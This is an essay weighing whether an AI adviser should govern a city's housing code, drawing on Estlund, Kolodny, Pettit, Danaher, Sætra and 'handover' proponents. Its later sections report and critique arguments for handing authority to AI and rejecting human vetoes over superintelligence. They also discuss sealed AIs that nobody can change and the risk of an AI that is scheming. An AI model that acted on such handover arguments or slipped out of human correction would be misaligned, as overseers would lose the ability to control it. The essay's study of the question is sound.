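Joint authors also need to know something about what they are choosing, and to reach their views with some independence. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that real voters fall so far short of both that elections don't convey a popular will about policy. Voters mostly choose a party out of social identity and loyalty, and then adopt its views. "Ideas flow downward to the people," Achen says in Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016).

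There is good evidence for this downward flow. *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (Lovett 2020) describes work by Gabriel Lenz, who surveyed the same people several times. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. About 70% of the public had supported the idea before the candidates debated it. Afterwards, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position adopted it, while Bush supporters who had opposed the idea became much more likely to favour it. Lenz found clear evidence of the same pattern in seven of nine other cases. David Broockman and Daniel Butler had state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them about a policy. Letters that merely stated the legislator's position changed opinions, and adding more argument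 made no difference.

Voters might still govern in a cruder way, by removing governments that perform badly. Achen and Bartels think that voters do this poorly too, because they have short memories and blame governments for events outside their control. During the Great Depression, for example, voters in many countries voted out whichever party was in office, left or right. This is a problem for Lovett and Zuehl's main illustration of joint authorship, the creation of Social Security. They ask readers to imagine that many Democrats voted for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 with the shared aim of creating it. If those voters mainly wanted to punish Herbert Hoover for the slump, Social Security did not express their shared intention.

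The book's most famous evidence is also its weakest. Achen and Bartels report that a series of shark attacks on the New Jersey shore in 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote there. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall compared every fatal shark attack in American history with county election results from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. The New Jersey result shrank under other reasonable methods, and part of it depended on errors in the data. As Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* points out, the book's larger questions remain despite such flaws, and its findings about Social Security don't depend on the shark evidence.

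However, voters do better than they would by guessing. Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in presidential elections from 1972 to 1996 if they had been fully informed. On average, a voter's actual chance of backing a given candidate differed from this estimate by about ten percentage points, compared with about twenty if people had voted at random. Voters' knowledge therefore brought them roughly halfway from guessing to an informed choice. The public also influences policy in a way that is hard to detect in how people vote, because politicians avoid policies they expect the public to reject.

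Lovett thinks the pessimistic findings are broadly right, and takes them to show that citizens fall short of the ideal of self-government. He imagines a democracy where voters know nothing and believe whatever their leaders tell them, but the leaders are all wise and kind. Its policies are excellent, yet something still seems to be missing, and it would be hard to explain why without that ideal. Habermas similarly admits that the way power really works differs widely from his account of how citizens' discussions become law, but he doesn't think this makes the account useless.

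An ideal is a weaker reason to keep the council if people don't meet it. Lovett grants that if voters' shortcomings already frustrate their autonomy, there is less reason not to cede power to experts. He adds that experts wouldn't supply the missing autonomy, since an interest rate set by the Federal Reserve expresses the Reserve's will and not the public's. So residents who hand decisions to the adviser may mostly be giving up the chance to become authors. That chance is probably better in a city than in a nation, because residents know their own rents and streets. Lovett and Zuehl also suggest that smaller communities may have less disagreement, less ignorance and higher participation. They compare citizens to grown children, whose parents may owe them the freedom to decide even if they use it badly.

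The adviser could improve that chance by explaining housing policy to the residents, but its explanations might also make their views less independent. Lovett imagines a master rhetorician who can convince people of anything but this time uses only good reasons. He is inclined to think that the listeners' autonomy still suffers, because the rhetorician could just as easily have misled them. Similarly, the residents might learn from the adviser and vote for a sensible code. If the adviser could as easily have talked them into the opposite code, they would have a weak claim to be authors of the one they chose.

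## The case from equality and freedom from domination

A tenant can agree with every line of the AI adviser's housing code and still question its right to tell her where she may live. Her objection doesn't depend on what the adviser decides. Philosophers developed objections like hers against human rulers such as experts, aristocrats and slave masters, and some of these arguments are much weaker when the ruler is a machine.

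### Why knowing better doesn't make anyone boss

The political philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how people reached them.
2. Some people know those standards better than others do.
3. Their better knowledge justifies their having authority over everyone else.

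Estlund grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. He denies that this gives those people authority, the moral power to require others to act. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about a patient's illness than the patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so a ruler needs some other justification.

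Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be one that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, but he lets many mistaken views count. He argues that even if the pope knew God's will directly, it wouldn't follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applies this to giving economists or graduates more votes. He rejects the extra votes because some citizens could reasonably doubt that these groups would decide better. He doesn't say whether the reasons for doubt are strong.

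Democracy might seem to fail the same test, since reasonable people also doubt that majorities decide well. Estlund answers that a majority rules the minority only in the decision at hand, whereas unequal voting rights place some people formally and permanently under others, and this further relationship needs its own justification. Jason Brennan, who defends a moderate epistocracy in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, concedes that such a system seems to fail Estlund's test but thinks universal suffrage is more unjust.

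An AI ruler would avoid part of this objection. Estlund objects to ranking some citizens above others in political wisdom, and the adviser isn't a citizen. If it ruled, nobody would have to accept that a neighbour had better judgment, and a landlord who would never accept rule by a professor might accept it from a machine. But residents could still reasonably doubt the machine. One might believe that only someone who has been cold or poor can judge what people owe each other, and another that moral insight comes through prayer. Both may be wrong about the adviser. Since mistaken views can qualify, and the adviser would rule these residents permanently, Estlund's requirement seems to exclude it.

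The exclusion need not be permanent, because Estlund also cares about results. He points out that few people would replace elections with coin tosses, even though a coin toss would give everyone the same zero chance of changing the outcome. Estlund (2009) concludes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that democratic laws bind people partly because democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified views could accept. If every reasonable resident came to trust the adviser, it would be acceptable in the same way and more accurate than the council, so Estlund's argument would favour it. Reasonable residents might all come to trust its forecasts, though they may never all trust its moral judgment.

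### Whether anyone is the inferior of a machine

Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) defends democracy on grounds of social equality rather than autonomy. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy, as a slave stands beneath a master.

Kolodny doesn't object to every difference in power. Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* lists several conditions that Kolodny thinks can make one harmless. The power may be limited to a certain place, like a flight attendant's over passengers, or to certain matters, like a teacher's over students. It also helps if the weaker party can leave. Few of these limits apply to a government, whose laws cover most of life and are hard to escape. On this view, equal votes matter because they keep the people who make the laws from becoming everyone else's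 superiors.

Perhaps the adviser cannot be anyone's superior. As Icardi explains, Kolodny thinks a person can be inferior only to another natural person, so nobody can be the inferior of an artificial entity. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) reports that Kolodny also considers it a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. A flood has great power over a riverside street, but none of the residents is its inferior. If the adviser is like the flood, all the city's residents are equals under it. They would be more equal than they are now, because no councillor would have more say over housing than a cleaner. Kolodny's argument would then give the city no reason to keep the council, and perhaps a reason to dismiss it.

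But unlike a flood, the adviser would issue fines and hear appeals. Pettit notes that Kolodny makes inferiority partly a matter of attitude. It arises when the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or when the weaker party submits out of fear or gratitude. Residents might feel grateful to an adviser that found them a flat, or afraid of one that could evict them. Kolodny's exemption for machines makes sense if his complaint is about rank among fellow humans, but he has little reason for it if the complaint is about what submission does to the person who submits. He suggests that people dislike subordination because of a legacy of pecking orders in other social animals. This doesn't settle the matter, since people with that legacy may respond to a talking machine much as they would to a powerful person.

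Even on the friendlier reading, equality doesn't clearly require a vote. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses inequalities that come from a society's material and symbolic frameworks. One remedy he describes is to give people equal influence over those frameworks, and another is to change them so that they give nobody more power, authority or unearned regard than anyone else. An AI ruler could make that change without consulting the residents. *Democracy and Social Equality* goes further, arguing from a series of cases that political inequality is at best contingently related to social inequality, even when all the rulers are human.

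### The master who never interferes

Pettit's complaint applies more readily to machines. The Romans called a slave unfree even if a kindly master let him do as he pleased for twenty years, because he still depended on the master's will, and the master could have changed his mind.

For Pettit, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent who can interfere more or less at will dominates the other person, even without interfering. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions may let her speak freely at election time, but she then speaks with the employer's permission. Pettit is most concerned about power over basic liberties, such as moving house or managing one's own affairs. He thinks people are secure enough in these liberties if they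 can look others in the eye without the others' power giving them good reason for fear or deference.

Pettit counts collective agents as possible dominators, so a dominator doesn't need a human body. The adviser appears to have beliefs and aims and to act on them, as companies do in List and Pettit's account. Some philosophers would say that even things that aren't agents can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Sharon Krause's mother urged her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps, and suggests that an ideology may have dominated them both. On that view, a formula for setting rents could dominate a city.

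An AI that governs without ever interfering wrongly still interferes. If it fines a landlord for adding a storey, it changes his options. Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked rather than unjust, so the landlord may have a complaint even if the fine is fair. His complaint depends on whether anything other than the AI's own will limits what it can do to him.

An adviser that *could not* do wrong would be a harder case. The kindly master might wake up in a different mood, but engineers might prove that the adviser will never evict a family without good cause. If the proof depends on a court having to sign every eviction, the adviser can't evict at will and doesn't dominate the family in that respect. If it depends on the adviser's good values, the family is still subject to the adviser's will, however reliable that will is. A defender of AI rule could reply that nobody has good reason to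 fear a will that cannot change. Pettit leaves some room for this reply, since he doesn't demand absolute protection and thinks that social norms may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour. But other people enforce those norms, while the adviser would be restrained only by its own values. That difference seems real, though it is small compared with a proof that no family will ever lose its home unfairly.

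Kolodny thinks Pettit's standard demands too much. Icardi discusses Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community but has no wish to, and goes to live on a nearby hill. By Pettit's standard the giant still dominates the community, whereas Kolodny denies that anyone there is his inferior. By the same reasoning, a mugger with a gun seems to dominate everyone in the park whom he could shoot. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke avoids this result by counting only power that rests on the structure of a society, and not on luck such as finding someone alone. The adviser's power over housing would still count under her narrower definition, because it would come from the city's own laws.

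### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Algocracy is rule in which algorithms make or fix the decisions that bind people. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word more broadly, so that it includes systems in which officials still sign the decisions but algorithms organise the information and limit what the officials can do. He models his argument on Estlund's:

1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
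2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can take part and understand.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. Workers know the purpose of the system, but they can't find anything without the computer. Danaher fears that governments could reach the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

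Danaher argues that a state respects its citizens as moral equals only if they can examine the factors that its programs rely on. In his view, they need more than a rough idea of how a system works, for instance that a tax program looks for likely evaders. He doubts that governments will build systems open to such scrutiny, because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, people often can't tell why a machine-learning system produced a result, and each new program interacts with many others.

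The claim about understanding is weaker now than when Danaher made it. He was writing mainly about programs that search large databases for patterns, whereas the city's adviser could explain a zoning rule to every resident in plain language and answer their questions. Its explanation might not match the process that produced the rule, but the same is true of many politicians' explanations. The claim about participation has held up better, because a resident who understands the rule perfectly still had no part in making it.

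Danaher considers two remedies and expects neither to succeed. The first is resistance, meaning blocking or dismantling the systems. That would be difficult because the technology is everywhere and people stop noticing it. It would also give up benefits, such as finding tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, argues that automated decisions can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks the possible gain in fairness counts against resistance.

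The other remedy is to accommodate the systems while keeping people involved, and Danaher examines four ways of doing so. A law could require human review, but if only experts understood the system, everyone else would have to trust them, which would be epistocracy. Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking, but modest improvements wouldn't let anyone follow a system that handles billions of pieces of data. Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but recordings don't explain an algorithm. Each citizen could also have a personal AI assistant. Danaher compares this to the human-computer teams that were then playing the best chess, and notes that the human partner often did best by deferring to the computer. Chess programs have since become strong enough to do without the human. Danaher thinks combining legal review with human enhancement is the most promising answer,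 but doubts that the enhancements will arrive in time.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that Danaher oversimplifies. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate when it results in violations of the public's rights or of rulers' duties to the public, but not by itself. A minister who closes a shelter and won't say why has broken a duty to the people who slept there. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so standards of legitimacy made for human rulers don't apply to them with quite the same force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

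This objection works well against blaming the adviser, but less well against blaming the council that installed it. If councillors must give reasons for closing a shelter, they can hardly escape that duty by buying a machine that closes shelters without giving any. A resident might also think a ruler with no duties is a bad one, since it would owe her nothing when it treated her badly. Volkov's reply is also weaker against Estlund's argument, which depends on whether residents could accept the adviser's claim to authority, not on what the adviser owes them.

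### Who can change the adviser

The adviser considered so far rules alone, but people trained it, and someone may still be able to alter it. Danaher considers this possibility and answers that the systems may become too advanced for their makers to understand, and that if they don't, the makers will be an epistocracy, a group that rules because it knows more.

If the company that built the adviser can retrain it at will, the residents have human superiors again. Kolodny's argument then applies to the executives and engineers as individuals, not to the company or the machine. He and Pettit might disagree about an executive who secretly kept a password and never used it. By Pettit's definition, she dominates the residents if she knows what the password lets her do. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, the residents are not her inferiors until she uses or welcomes her power, or until they learn of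 it and submit.

The company could instead make the adviser impossible for anyone to change. Its makers would then resemble the people who wrote an old constitution, who shaped everyone's lives once and have no further say. Or the city could let residents change or remove the adviser by a majority of equal votes. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, and the same reasoning should apply to an AI that they control. The table shows which of the four philosophers would have grounds to object in each city.

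| | The company can retrain the adviser | Nobody can change it | Residents can change it by equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estlund | Yes | Yes, while any reasonable resident doubts it | Probably not |
| Kolodny | Yes | No | No |
| Pettit | Yes | Yes, if the adviser is an agent | Not if the votes really control it |
| Danaher | Yes | Yes | Yes, if residents can't follow its reasoning |

Kolodny's argument therefore rules out government by AI only when a few people control the AI. The other three arguments can rule it out even when no human controls it, but each depends on a further claim. One requires that reasonable people still doubt the adviser, another that it has a will of its own, and the third that people can't take part in its decisions and understand them.

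Kolodny's and Pettit's arguments also lead to opposite conclusions about sealing the adviser. Sealing it would free the residents from the company, which is all that Kolodny's argument requires, so a city that cared only about rank could put a sealed machine permanently in charge of its housing. But sealing would also leave no one able to stop the adviser, and for Pettit that would make its power over the residents complete. To avoid domination, the city would have to keep the power to change the adviser, and its residents would have to be capable of using it.

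## The case for handing decisions to AI that decides better

When the council rejects a better housing code, the families who stay in shelters suffer most. Some of them voted against the council, and their children couldn't vote at all. People who favour a handover point to such harms and argue that residents get to write their own code partly by leaving other people without homes.

The essayist Scott Alexander, who has many readers in Silicon Valley, defends this kind of view in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). As Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI*, Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even if that harms human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible. He describes five forms of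 AI rule and seems to prefer the most sweeping, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Alexander also argues that the state is a service provider, and that people may automate services. Much of a city's work fits this description. Nobody loses anything important if software schedules the rubbish collection. A housing code is a harder case because it settles what landlords and tenants owe each other, and a tenant who dislikes the terms can't easily switch to another provider. A supporter of handover could reply that settling disputes fairly is a service too, and that most tenants would rather have it done well than take part in it.

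Mills reports that supporters often compare government to driving. They say that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same logic, they argue, once AI has clearly proved better than people at averting disasters, it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to leave that job to people. The argument is convincing for cars because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better and few people would accept more deaths for the pleasure of driving, but residents agree much less about what a housing code is for.

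### The magical decision box

The philosophical argument is older than the current dispute. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, built it from three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should adopt the policies that are best by that standard.
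3. In certain areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

It seems to follow that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" whose origin and workings are unknown. People give the box goals and constraints, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests it far outperforms human experts, and nobody has found a major error.

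Sætra considers five objections to using the box. The first is that people need political activity to flourish, as Aristotle seems to have thought. He replies that Aristotle can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and he questions how politically active people are now. The second is that a government is illegitimate if people don't take part in it. He answers that people would still debate society's goals as equals, and that all of them would be equally excluded from making policy. He adds that on some theories legitimacy comes from security or good results.

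The third objection is that machines aren't capable of morality and so shouldn't decide matters that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would also rule out self-driving cars and the software that helps decide who gets bail, and that nobody tests politicians for morality. But someone who already dislikes bail software will gladly accept ruling it out. The other two objections are that people can't follow the machine's reasoning, and so must trust it, and that nobody is clearly responsible for what it decides. Sætra concludes that none of the five defeats the proposal, provided there are controls and a backup and humans set the society's direction.

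That last condition makes his technocracy much milder than a full handover, and he has since sounded even warier. In an interview with Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that societies always mix technocracy with democracy but should be wary of going "all out". According to the University of Oslo's summary, he concludes from his own argument that people who think human involvement in politics is important may need new and stronger defences of it.

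### Virtue, competence and speed

Others would let AI decide about goals as well. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The AIs in this proposal would study moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. The blogger thinks an AI that locked in today's values would be a disaster, much as it would have been if the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society.

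Bentham's Bulldog first argues that AI could in principle be far more virtuous than any person, because developers can aim at moral character from the start, whereas evolution wasn't directed at morality and left humans with only limited compassion. They think today's AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. They would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents, though they think Claude isn't yet coherent enough for the job. But pleasant conversation is weak evidence of what an AI would do with an army. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the friendliness could be a facade and would wait for better evidence before handing over anything important.

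The argument from competence is that some coming decisions will be very hard even for people with good values, such as how to divide up the resources of space without rivals wasting most of them in competition. The argument from speed is that AI may accelerate technology so much that even the fastest human decision-makers can't keep up. This is a good reason to let machines respond to a cyberattack, but it has little bearing on a housing code, which can wait until next month's meeting.

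A claim about how much is at stake underlies all three arguments. Bentham's Bulldog compares a world run according to the correct values, a world run as a compromise among reasonable moral views, and an unguided world like the present one. They guess that the compromise has less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. They think the gaps are this large because plausible moral theories disagree radically about what a good future contains. For example, totalists want the greatest possible sum of welfare, while critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. A universe filled with barely happy people could therefore be close to ideal for a totalist but worse than an empty one for a critical-level theorist.

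Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would get such questions right, because they rarely ask them. Most people ignore the suffering of wild animals without having thought about it. They might ignore the suffering of conscious AIs in the same way.

Some arithmetic shows what these guesses imply. Let the best world be worth 1 and the unguided, human-run world 0.01, and let *p* be the chance that a handover leads to the best world. If a failed handover is worth nothing, handing over is the better bet whenever *p* is above 1%. If a failed handover is as bad as the best world is good, its value is −1, and handing over is better only when

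*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.01,

so *p* must be above 50.5%. In the second case the low value of the human-run world hardly matters. If it were worth ten times as much, the required chance would rise only to 55%. The case for a handover therefore depends heavily on how bad a failed one would be, and on whether anyone could tell in advance that it would fail.

### The six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that met six conditions.

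| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, either because it behaves well when it could get away with misbehaving or because researchers can read its motives from its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and more skill than the best human philosophers, perhaps as judged by a survey of the profession |
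| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough for each decision it takes on, and immense superiority before it takes on most of them |
| Testing | Success with lower stakes, such as running a company, then a period in which humans make the big decisions in consultation with AI |

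The first and third conditions are hard to combine. Evaluators can check only the values an AI has at the time, but this AI is supposed to change its values afterwards, perhaps to ones the evaluators would have rejected. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people should first make sure the AI is very good at philosophy and then trust it to find out whether anything is objectively valuable and, if so, what. If nothing is, the AI should look for a reasonable compromise among human values. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second condition.

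Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans are poor at ethics, but humans would have to certify that the AI was good at it, which may weaken the case for handing it decisions. People can often recognise skill they lack. A beginner can tell that Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated chess player, is good at chess because he wins. Ethics has no comparable test, and philosophers who disagree about totalism will probably also disagree about whether an AI that accepts it has reasoned well. Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethical answers are hard to verify but thinks AI has a decent chance of eventually finding them, and would expect even an improved Claude that had not solved ethics to do better than people.

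They also worry that companies or governments would build AIs to serve their own interests. They suggest building the AIs that will govern through an international project, or having governments act on a plan only when the leading companies' AIs all agree on it. Such agreement would be less reassuring if the AIs had learned the same mistakes from much the same text. If the handover came early, Bentham's Bulldog would also want a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, for humans to take power back.

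### Whether people would lose their say

Bentham's Bulldog gives three replies to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humanity. The first is that human rule may exclude far more beings than AI rule would. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, and humans might give those minds no rights. One of the proposals for a handover is to give digital minds votes. This reply depends on whether AIs can be conscious, which nobody knows. Even if they can, humans could pass laws to protect them without giving up the power to legislate, though humans' past treatment of outsiders gives some reason to doubt that they would.

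Bentham's Bulldog adds that if disenfranchising humans were wrong, AIs that reasoned better about morality would realise this and leave more decisions to people. They might, but humans would then govern themselves with the AIs' permission, and so would be in the same position as Pettit's slave with the kindly master.

The second reply is a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AIs would use the rest of the universe for morally important projects. Bentham's Bulldog expects this to satisfy most people, because they care little about distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach anyway. Humans would probably go on making serious moral mistakes close to home, but Bentham's Bulldog considers this acceptable in exchange for good values everywhere else.

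Under this compromise, the city's residents would keep control of its housing code and of almost every other law people have cared about. Bentham's Bulldog can concede most of what a defender of authorship wants because, on this view, nearly all the value at stake lies elsewhere. People would still depend on much more powerful AIs to respect the boundary, and some would object to what happened beyond it. Bentham's Bulldog grants that most humans might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

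The third reply is that taking part in decisions may be valuable only for its results. Societies don't let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop. Bentham's Bulldog finds this view plausible but doesn't defend it in detail. The cancer example supports leaving medical questions to doctors, but it doesn't show that doctors should decide how a country splits its spending between cancer and schools.

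Bentham's Bulldog also offers a fallback argument to readers who think participation is valuable in itself. They estimate that a handover would benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised, and argue that taking away one person's vote would be worth it if that prevented a war that wiped out a continent. Most people would probably agree about the war. But the difference between the council's code and the adviser's is much smaller, perhaps a few hundred families in shelters, so the size of the benefit can't settle the resident's question on its own.

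### Who is said to hold the view

Mills cites people who know of internal discussions at Anthropic and describe a consensus among some of its staff that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases this would be the right choice if done safely. The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how many employees hold this view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often publicly supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the framing uncharitable at best and thinks the story's phrase "top AI executives" is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI, a competitor.

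The only estimate of how many people hold this view comes from Teslo, a scientist and writer. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of it, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside the labs. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and based her estimate on conversations there, not on a survey. People who discuss the view with a newcomer may not be typical of their colleagues.

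The figure also mixes people who want a handover with people who merely expect one. Parekh notes that the views Teslo describes range from welcoming AI rule to resignation, but Williams repeats Teslo's estimate as a measure of support. Teslo's own essay opens with a lab employee who sees no future for humanity other than handover but calls it "not my preferred outcome". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles but that people don't always think it's good. Mowshowitz dislikes handover but knows of no better plan for living with superintelligence, and so sees not building it as the only real alternative. These reports make it likely that many people close to AI development expect some kind of handover, but we can't tell from them how many would choose one.

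### From "would decide better" to "should decide"

The argument for handing decisions to AI needs a premise linking better decisions to the right to make them. Sætra's second premise, that a society should adopt the best policies as judged by its moral values, provides this link. He reasonably says that an honest evaluation shouldn't assume at the start that democracy is valuable. But his premise isn't neutral either, because it treats politics as a search for good policies and leaves the value of people making them themselves to be raised later as an objection.

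A more modest premise is that the better decider should decide when the gain in results is greater than what people lose by not deciding for themselves. Few people would reject this. But under this premise, supporters of handover must show how much better the AI would be, and both sides must say how much self-government is worth.

The case for a handover also depends on the sense in which the AI is "better". If the adviser is only better at forecasting, the council can use its forecasts and go on making the decisions. If everyone would prefer the adviser's code by their own standards, the council has every reason to pass it, and a handover would mainly save time and guard against stubborn councillors. A handover adds most to advice when people have heard the AI's reasons, remain unconvinced, and are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog expects an AI's most important recommendations to be ones that people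 oppose, such as drastic action on behalf of wild animals. They point out that people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong rarely stop, so being told the truth may not be enough. They therefore also reject leaving humans in charge with AI advisers, and compare a human veto over a superintelligence to a chess novice's veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves.

Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so the comparison with chess works for checking subsidy applications but not for a dispute about what the city should be like. For the argument to succeed in such a dispute, the AI would have to be a better judge of what is right. That is the hardest kind of superiority to demonstrate, and Estlund would add that being right doesn't by itself give a judge authority over others.

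Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this by arguing that people have a reason to pursue whatever they would care about after ideal reflection. In the same way, someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason not to drink, even if they don't know about the poison. Most of us would also let a bystander knock the glass away because the drinker wants to live, but a resident who opposes apartment towers may understand the adviser's case perfectly and still want a quiet street.

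The reply is much stronger when the harm falls on someone else. Few people think that a majority's right to govern itself includes a right to keep slaves, and many countries let courts overrule elected lawmakers who violate basic rights. If the council's code left families on the street while homes stood empty, a power to strike down that part of the code might be justified, and perhaps an AI should hold it. But that power would only prevent certain wrongs, and the council would still decide everything else about housing. To justify giving the adviser the whole code, its supporters would have to say how many extra families in shelters are too many to accept so that residents can write their own rules, and an instrumentalist would say that even one is too many.

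## The case for people choosing aims and AI choosing means

The residents could say what they want from housing and let the adviser work out how to get it. The council doesn't have to choose between writing every line of the housing code and giving up all of it. The residents would still decide what kind of city they lived in, and families in shelters would benefit from the adviser's skill, provided the residents wanted fewer people in shelters.

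The American political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a similar division of labour with human experts in mind. In 2008 he wrote that citizens have "the task of defining the aims the society is to pursue", while legislators devise the means. Jason Brennan quotes the passage in a 2017 post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians and explains the reasoning behind it. Citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to know which means are best, and they can't all do that.

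The proposal is also meant to protect equality. In a later chapter, *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), Christiano asks how a democracy can use expert knowledge and still treat its citizens as equals. If experts only work out how to achieve the aims that citizens choose, an economist has no more say than a bus driver over a city's aims. This division of labour also suits voters who have little reason to study policy because one vote almost never changes a result. Economists call this rational ignorance, and Christiano discusses it together with the division of labour in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019).

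In the city, the residents might vote to keep rents from rising faster than wages, to build 5,000 homes in ten years and to leave the riverside gardens alone. Christiano would have the council turn these aims into a code. If the adviser did that instead, the councillors would only put the aims into clear instructions and check the results. The councillors' role would shrink, but the residents never wrote the code. On Lovett and Zuehl's account of joint authorship, the residents would still have authored whatever their shared aims brought about, such as steadier rents, but not the parking rules the adviser chose as a means to those aims.

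Residents also need to be able to tell whether the means serve their aims. A human planner who loves towers can present them as the only way to reach a target, but rival planners, journalists and party staff often know enough to show that this is false. If nobody could follow an AI adviser's reasoning, residents could only compare the results with what they had asked for, and a zoning mistake may take a decade to become apparent.

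Letting people choose aims and AI choose means makes most sense if the AI is better than people at forecasting but not at judging what is right. If it is better at both, supporters of AI decision-making will want it to choose the aims too. Bentham's Bulldog expects much of the benefit of handing decisions to AI to come from better aims, and so would see this compromise as leaving humans in charge of the part they do worst.

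### What AI company leaders have proposed

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies offered looser versions of the same idea. Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a lecture at Harvard in October and turned it into *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay about where AI is taking society in the long run. The essay states his own views, not OpenAI's. The consensus of the title is the industry's expectation that AI will surpass people and come to run governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told his audience that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He said he rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy".

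Part of Ball's case is a forecast. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. But a slow change can still end up complete, and employment figures don't show who should make decisions. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and that liberalism might have to give up many of its basic principles if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people.

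In August, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) had stated the principle behind the lecture, which is that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", however strange the forms they take. Direction in this sense is close to Christiano's choice of aims. Ball adds that elections alone won't secure that primacy. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight, work and pay taxes, and that need has given ordinary people bargaining power. If machines did all of this, people could go on voting and still lose control. In the city, a council that set the aims but relied on the adviser to collect taxes and inspect buildings would have little power to insist on those aims.

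Dario Amodei has divided decisions between people and AI in two different ways. The first, as Mills reports, depends on what is at stake. AI would take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" once society had adapted, and people would keep many others. Under this division, the adviser might order the evacuation of a burning block while the residents decided how their streets should look. But some safety questions are also questions about aims. A stricter fire code saves lives and raises rents, and a forecast can't settle how much rent a tenant should pay for a slightly lower risk of dying.

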